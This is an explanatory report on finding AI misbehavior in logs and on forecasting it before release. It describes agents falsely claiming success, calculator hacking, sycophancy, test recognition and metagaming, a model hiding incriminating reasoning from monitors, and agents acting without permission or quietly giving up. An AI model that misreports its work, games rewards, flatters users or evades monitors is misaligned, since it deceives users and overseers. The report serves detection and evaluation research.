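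The review also found faults in τ-bench. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the policy makes non-refundable. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel it, change it or add insurance, and then offered a new flight for $186, which the policy allows. The model playing the customer accepted, but it included the marker that ends the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not book the flight. GPT-5 still received full marks because the database had not changed.

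If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have scored zero. The task's written criteria forbid only canceling or changing the original reservation, but the scoring also compares the whole database with the expected one and penalizes any difference. Whoever wrote the task apparently hadn't considered that an agent might refuse the request and then sell the customer another ticket.

Mistral's agent also received full marks on this task. It offered a made-up flight, then promised a cancellation and a $100 certificate, both against policy. The conversation ended before it could carry out the cancellation.

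The faulty ending also affects the violation counts. GPT-5's run failed execution consistency because the agent never made the booking, but the simulator had ended the conversation before it could. (The run still contained a real violation, because the agent had tried to transfer the customer to a human after she refused.) The same early ending caused four of Mistral's 14 failures on this check, so some of the cases where agents appear to promise an action and not take it are due to the simulator.

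### Confident endings mislead LLM judges

Procedure-Aware Evaluation starts from runs that the benchmark has already counted as successes. In ordinary use there may be no such record, so a judge has to decide whether the agent finished the job at all. Advani's study of false success tested this harder problem on a newer version of τ-bench, and simple text classifiers beat every LLM judge. In 616 of 1,730 failed runs (36 percent), the agent ended by claiming to have done something that the database showed it hadn't.

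Advani tried five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, with five different prompts. Confident closing messages misled them. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with phrases like "successfully" as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs where the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, an AUROC of 0.64, when Advani deleted the closing message, compared with 0.58 when the message was left in. Giving it the exact task requirements didn't raise its score above 0.64.

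The classifiers that did better only count words and pairs of words, giving less weight to those that appear in many runs. They have no built-in information about airlines, but they learn from labeled examples which wording tends to accompany a false claim. The table compares one of them with the best judge when each flags 10 percent of runs.

| Detector | False successes caught | Flags that were right |
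|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 72% | 50% |
| Best LLM judge | 13% | 58% |

The two results aren't directly comparable, because false successes appear to have made up about 7 percent of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45 percent in the judge's. At that rate, even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22 percent of them by flagging 10 percent of runs. The higher share of false successes also inflates the judge's precision. On the classifier's mix of runs, only about 11 percent of the judge's flags would have been right, so the classifier still does much better. The classifier's 72 percent is probably optimistic, though, because it fits the classifier's AUROC of 0.94 on familiar tasks better than its 0.83 on new ones.

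The judges did no better without a closing message to mislead them. In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps such as email and payments through code, an agent reports its result by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Agents that falsely reported success had often read a lot of data and changed nothing. A classifier trained on the sequence of commands had an AUROC of 0.95, while the best judge had 0.54. When Advani told the judges that commands that only read data can't complete a task that requires a change, GPT-4o improved from 0.39 to 0.54, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.37 to 0.27, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

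The classifiers do worse in domains they weren't trained on. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69, though adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to around 0.8. Advani also rewrote the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style, which changed the verdicts of both the classifiers and the judges in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. All five judges are more than a year old, and current models may do better.

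These results don't contradict the manual review that confirmed 124 of 131 flags. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the policy and asked about specific mismatches, such as a quoted price that no tool had returned, whereas Advani's judges had to determine whether the whole task was complete. The manual review also measured precision but not recall.

False claims of success also occur outside benchmarks. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases in around 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions.

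### What counts as sound practice

Kirgis and colleagues argue that fixing benchmarks doesn't remove the need to read logs, because designers can't foresee every shortcut and some behavior doesn't affect the result. For example, an agent that considers deceiving its testers and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considers it. They recommend deciding first what the analysis has to establish, because this determines how much proof it needs. Someone looking for an agent that deletes a database needs only a few confirmed incidents. Flags for such a rare event are quick to check by hand, so the search should be broad enough to miss very little. But to report how often agents cheat, a researcher has to know how often the search raises false alarms and how often it misses cheating.

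*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller procedure, which covers chatbot conversations as well as agents. It draws on work at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR, and CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards. The steps are to define the purpose, organize the logs, read some by hand, narrow the question to signals that a reader could point to, build a detector, validate it, and only then use the results.

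They illustrate it with agents that scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity challenges. Reading logs by hand showed that some agents had refused to take key steps. A search for words like "dangerous" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others because the models phrased them in many ways. The team then wrote a rubric for an LLM judge with four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The judge chose the right category for 99 percent of 400 logs that a researcher had labeled. Reviewing those results revealed that the rubric didn't cover agents that had quietly given up and called the challenge unsolvable. The team added this behavior to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the judge on the same labeled logs again, though a fresh set would have been a fairer test of the new wording.

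Much of the guide's advice concerns ways in which a judge can go wrong without anyone noticing:

- Have the judge explain its reasoning and cite the relevant lines before it gives a verdict, since judges sometimes report content that isn't in the log.
- Read successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut.
- Have people label the validation logs without seeing the judge's verdicts.
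- Include logs that the judge did not flag.
- Check whether the judge favors its own output, and validate again after switching to another model.

By this standard, both *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* and *Beyond Task Completion* fall short on unflagged logs. Many other studies probably do too, because the work is tedious. If a judge flags 100 of 2,000 runs and people find 2 problems in a random sample of 100 unflagged ones, the best estimate is 38 missed problems, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 130. The open questions that Dubois and colleagues list include how large a validation sample should be, how much a judge's accuracy drops on longer logs, and how much its verdicts vary when it reads the same log twice.

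Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that a detailed log is not necessarily sufficient evidence for a given claim. A log may record every command an agent issued but omit what the agent had permission to do, so a reader can't tell whether an action was authorized. Only about a fifth of the analysis methods that the survey compares can work while the agent is still running. The rest could only report a $209 charge to a customer who had agreed to $69 after the run had ended.

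## ChatGPT using its browser as a calculator

GPT-5.1 Thinking, which ran in ChatGPT from November 2025, sometimes did arithmetic in its web-browsing tool and then behaved as if it had run a search. For example, if a user asks how much a 17 percent increase would add to a rent of $1,450, the model might enter 1450 × 0.17 in the browser, get $246.50, and present the figure as something it looked up. This misleads the user about where the figure came from, but because the figure is correct, a check of the answer would find nothing wrong and the user has little reason to complain.

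OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward), like the boat's circling in CoastRunners. Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) says GPT-5.1 learned to call the search tool superficially. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, lists calculator hacking among deceptive behaviors as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

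OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was more common than any other misaligned behavior in the four models studied. In the next model, GPT-5.2, it fell to about 11 in 100,000 replies. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6 percent of real use, significantly less than GPT-5.1, so calculator hacking was a very small part of its deception.

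Reading logs can reveal such a fault once people are using the model. OpenAI has also tried to find and measure faults before release.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method that has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user and discard the rest.
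2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kind to the list. For each kind on the list, fix the instructions for an LLM judge and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

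The new model writes only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, of which eleven concerned harmful content or sensitive conversations and nine misaligned behavior, such as making up facts or calculator hacking. The team removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

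The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. Those rates therefore couldn't have influenced the forecasts, but OpenAI didn't have the final forecasts when it released the model.

### Predicting which faults will become more common

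OpenAI already had a set of tests called Challenging Prompts, built from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these tests on harmful content, the only area Challenging Prompts covers. In 13 cases, a kind of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

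Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where those tests had recorded no failures for any model and so couldn't predict the direction of change. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the older tests in 7, a difference that could easily be chance. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9.

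The simulation also gives a rate directly, while Challenging Prompts needs a statistical adjustment to produce one. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across all three forecast models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure overstates how good the forecasts are, because some faults are a hundred times more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

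### No better than assuming that nothing changes

The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this simple assumption, and the results did not support it. They scored each forecast with a standard penalty. If p is the predicted rate and q the real one, the penalty is

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals q. The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average penalty was slightly higher (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). Three faults account for most of that difference. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies, and a positive number in the last column means that the simulation did worse than assuming no change.

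| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Difference in penalty (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +996 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +570 |
| Misstating what tools did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −974 |
| The other 17 faults together | – | – | – | +54 |

The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of the third fault would triple, but it badly underestimated calculator hacking, whose real rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast was also lower than GPT-5.2's real rate, which suggested that calculator hacking would become rarer, but its rate more than tripled.

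Chance can't explain an error this large. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, it was based on about three flagged replies, whereas the real rate would have produced about 70.

Williams and colleagues emphasize that the simulation did better on large changes. When a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of 11 faults, compared with 3 of 9 when the rate changed less. OpenAI reasonably considers large changes the most important to predict. But selecting these cases puts the no-change assumption at a disadvantage, because it is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in all of them, and nobody knows before a release which faults will be in that group.

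In the GPT-5.4 system card, OpenAI took estimates from an early version of the method as a sign that very significant increases in misbehavior were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. After release, calculator hacking and misstatements about tools both occurred at about 3.2 times their GPT-5.2 rates. Both were still rare, and the card doesn't define "very significant", but such a check should detect a threefold increase.

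### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in ChatGPT. To separate these causes, the team had GPT-5.4 write new replies in real conversations it had already had. Both the model and the conversations matched actual use, so any difference in rates beyond chance must have come from the simulated conditions. These conditions caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

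The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT, which it has since fixed. Imitating tools is harder, because a web search returns different pages from one week to the next, and a coding agent reads and changes files that may no longer exist in the same form. An unreleased model also can't safely have access to live systems, because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Calculator hacking is a misuse of a tool, so it may be especially sensitive to such differences, although the study doesn't identify why that forecast was so low.

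For coding agents, OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. The second model had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5 percent when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

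That result is probably somewhat optimistic for future models, because the original session is less helpful when the new model acts differently from the old one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in a later test, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge, the simulated session won only 42 percent of the time.

Differences in what users ask are a smaller problem, but better software won't remove them. The rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI changing ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks. The team suggests using only the most recent conversations.

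### Would an audit have caught it?

Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking before real users encountered it. This is encouraging because nobody had to write a test for the fault in advance. But the team ran this check after they already knew about the fault, and calculator hacking was unusually common in GPT-5.1. It was also the only new fault in the study on which the audit could be tested, so the audit has succeeded in one case out of one.

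For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behavior. The team concluded that no such behavior occurred in more than about 0.003 percent of replies. By the rule of three, 700,000 replies without the behavior would give a limit of about 0.0004 percent. The team's limit is higher because they assumed that the audit needs at least ten examples to find a behavior, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviors at once. They also assumed that the audit never misses a behavior with ten or more examples, which one success can't establish.

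A test of a different monitor suggests that this assumption may be too optimistic. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rates misbehavior from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To imitate an unknown fault, engineers removed the description of a known one from the monitor's instructions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor still rated 95 percent of the level-3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. Most of these cases would therefore have missed the main human review, although OpenAI was developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

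In July 2026, OpenAI reported no calculator hacking in simulated conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, and no new kinds of misaligned behavior. The simulation had improved by then, but given the earlier forecast for GPT-5.4, a low rate in simulation isn't strong evidence of a low rate in real use. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use because it had changed the method. Comparing forecasts with what happens after release makes this method more accountable than ordinary testing, but only if the measurements stay the same long enough to compare.

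OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale it used, to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A deliberate search is better suited to such rare faults.

### Models that recognize tests

Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely seem to take them for tests. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that in 48 percent of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded.

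Williams and colleagues measured recognition in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They showed a separate copy of the model a finished conversation and asked whether it came from a test. They also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for statements that it was in an alignment test and, separately, for any thoughts about grading or oversight, which they call metagaming.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
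|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The first column may overstate the problem with ordinary tests. The classifier relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, and a model can be expected to recognize a mathematics competition. Recognizing a test when asked also doesn't mean that a model thinks about being tested while it works. On AIME, GPT-5.2 rarely thought about grading, and thinking about it would not obviously help the model cheat.

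The 26.8 percent figure comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests, "Sabotage safety eval", where the rate was 43.7 percent. The rate was zero in eight of the others. The close match between real and simulated use is more important, and it holds on all three measures.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, which is the easiest case. A new model has to continue a conversation that a different model began, and it might notice the change in style. But in July 2026 OpenAI also found very little metagaming when GPT-5.6 Sol continued conversations begun by GPT-5.5, and much more in some ordinary tests.

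These measures, and most of those for misaligned behavior, depend on models writing their reasoning openly, which is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the drop could come from misbehavior that the monitor no longer detects. Astra also mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being tested. The AI news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research considered its own tests of Astra of limited use for this reason.

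### Audits with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published without identifying details. Researchers can cut off these conversations in the same way, have a current model write the next reply, and give the replies to an LLM judge.

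Williams and colleagues tried this with about 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. On average, the estimated rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a fault less often in real use, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. WildChat is therefore useful for rough comparisons but too unreliable for a decision about a single fault.

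Using this method, Sheahan and Carroll reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's replies to WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to that in real use. The earlier replies in those conversations came from much older models, so GPT-5.1 was not simply copying an example.

Results were much worse for the six faults most closely connected with tools and long tasks, including calculator hacking. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting, so they gave an agent few opportunities to misreport what it did during a long task.

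Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, and a judge can use that reasoning to tell whether the model knew a statement was false. In Williams and colleagues' study, hiding the reasoning from the judge increased the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that estimates of concealed uncertainty lost the most accuracy.

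Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of faults. Eleven of the models had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of these models. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure how to interpret this. Ordinary conversations might reveal something about behavior when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall score might mostly reflect ordinary faults.

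An OpenAI judge may also favor replies from other OpenAI models. Changing the judge to o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The sample was too small to study most individual faults. At GPT-5.2's rate, 10,000 conversations would contain about one case of calculator hacking.

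## Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT, noticed by people before metrics

Users had little reason to complain about calculator hacking, because the sums were right. Complaints are even less likely to reveal flattery, because many people like it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model was sycophantic, meaning it praised and agreed with people whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

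### What OpenAI knew before the release

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behavior, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

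Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a vibe check. Some of them said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users with over-the-top language and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, OpenAI's testers had identified the fault before release, but OpenAI had no metric to confirm it.

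According to both accounts, OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. If a trial with real users measures the right thing, a vague objection from a few testers is normally weak evidence against its results.

### A trial that shared the reward's flaw

The update had added a reward to GPT-4o's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI combines many rewards, and it believes the changes in this update weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

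Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has 80 percent of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.66. If the two have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70. The switch happens when the main reward's weight falls below 60 percent, so a moderate change in the weights can make training encourage flattering replies instead of honest ones.

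The A/B test also used thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and how often people used ChatGPT, so it was a poor check on a model that had learned to get thumbs-up. The evaluation of the boat in CoastRunners had the same problem, since the boat was ranked by the same points used to train it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second account, OpenAI added that the update had changed how the model used memory and newer data, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the problem, but it doesn't report retraining the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

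Experiments support the idea that people reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants discussing personal conflicts rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted that model more. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the published version of this work, in which validating advice made people less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most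 useful advice.

### After the rollback

OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the release. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

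OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér* reports OpenAI's later measurements for GPT-5, released in August 2025, which suggest progress on flattery. In targeted tests, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

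In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission, although it was less lazy. OpenAI is now willing to stop a release over a model's behavior. But Pearl doesn't say whether tests or people revealed these regressions, so the case isn't evidence that people's impressions alone would be enough to stop one.

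### Counting goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked that the check include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common.

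A 175 percent increase means 2.75 times as many mentions, but it doesn't show how many there were. For example, the word could have gone from appearing in 4 of every 100,000 replies to 11. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming at the time, and someone reading a single conversation would have had no reason to report one harmless mention of a goblin.

A rising count also doesn't establish that a word is a tic, because users may simply be asking about goblins. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs, and they recommend measuring two shares:

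- I = replies containing the word / all replies
- U = replies containing the word where a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate / all replies

Suppose 50 of 10,000 replies mention frogs, and 45 of those answer questions about frogs. Then I, the share of replies that mention the word, is 0.5 percent, but U, the share that mention it for no good reason, is only 0.05 percent. If another 50 replies mention goblins, 40 of them for no good reason, I is the same but U is eight times as high. When OpenAI looked for related words, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

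### From the word to the reward

With GPT-5.4, both users and OpenAI's staff noticed many more creatures, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", gave 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. The number of mentions per response was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high with Nerdy as elsewhere. For instance, if a million responses contained 300 mentions, 200 of them would be in the 25,000 Nerdy responses, or 8 per thousand. The other 975,000 responses would contain 100, or about 0.1 per thousand.

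This narrowed the search but didn't identify the cause. The Nerdy instructions told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange, which might be enough to explain some of the goblin mentions. But mentions had been rising from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, it tended to score the answers with either word higher.

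That percentage is the share of datasets that favored creature words, not the share of goblin answers that earned a bonus, and it doesn't measure the size of the bonus. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the words made no difference, about half the datasets should favor them. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2 percent is 21, with 16 favoring creature words. Even with only 21 datasets, 16 or more would favor the words by chance only about 1 percent of the time, if the datasets were independent.

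It is less clear whether the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the same answer again would separate the two explanations, but OpenAI doesn't describe such a test. The distinction matters little for how the habit spread, since the model would learn to mention goblins either way.

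### How the goblins got out

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit spread beyond them, it tracked how often the model used creature words during training, with and without those instructions. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. In the example above, if Nerdy responses went from 8 mentions per thousand to 16, the others would go from 0.1 to 0.2. The increase in the others is hard to notice in any one conversation, but they made up nearly all of ChatGPT's responses.

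One explanation is that the same network writes in every personality, so a change that makes a word more likely under one set of instructions can make it more likely under all of them. OpenAI also describes a loop that could strengthen the effect:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the favored answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
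4. Some of these answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". These examples could have contributed to the loop, but the search doesn't show how much of the increase the loop caused.

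OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then used creature words less often. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that option. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the instructions that had first produced it.

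Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded by instructing the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. An instruction like this hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

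The investigation depended on having a word to search for. Once the researcher had suggested "goblin", OpenAI could count it in every response, compare personalities and test each reward. Flattery has no such marker, because "Great idea" may be an honest assessment. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that measuring sycophancy requires comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted.

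### Looking for conversations that go badly

OpenAI has also tried to find faults that nobody has described yet, by using the reactions of the people in the conversation. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes the method:

1. LLM judges read past ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and look for places where the user's mood gets worse.
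2. For each such conversation, a judge considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might have caused the change. It explains its verdict and quotes the evidence.
3. Models group the verdicts and summarize the common themes.

Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

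In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to do more, instead of taking the obvious next step, until the user asked it to stop. A judge that read each reply separately would probably have passed them all, since each offer is polite. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT misread the ambiguous request and wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data. The error would have been hard to spot without the user's reply.

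Luck played a larger part in some discoveries. A judge flagged a conversation because the user seemed distressed, but the distress was in messages the user wanted ChatGPT to polish. Those messages begged someone else for a gift card, and the judge decided that ChatGPT might be helping with a romance scam.

The summaries reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 sounding less warm than GPT-4o and making fewer untrue statements, even though nobody had told the judges what to look for. Newer judges also did better on a test set labeled by human experts. GPT-5 had a higher F1 score than o3, and o3 a higher one than o1, mainly because the stronger models missed fewer real problems. Their severity ratings, on a scale from 0 to 7, were also closer to the experts'. The test set contained a larger share of bad behavior than real traffic does, so a larger share of the judges' flags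 would be false in ordinary use.

Searching conversations where violations are twice as common is more efficient, but it can still miss most of them. Suppose users' moods worsen in 1,000 of 10,000 conversations, and 2 percent of those contain a violation, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The 1,000 conversations would contain 20 violations and the other 9,000 would contain 90, so searching only the conversations where moods worsen would find at most 20 of 110, or 18 percent. Sheahan doesn't report how often moods worsen, so the real share could be higher or lower.

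### When dissatisfied users don't show it

The method also depends on users revealing their dissatisfaction in what they write. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested this on 824 messages to ChatGPT from 107 conversations. The users had marked which of ChatGPT's replies dissatisfied them, and 17.8 percent of the messages followed such a reply. Saito and colleagues measured how well detectors could pick out these messages, using precision averaged over all levels of recall, on which guessing would score 17.8 percent. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9 percent from the user's message alone, and the best detector scored about 33 percent.

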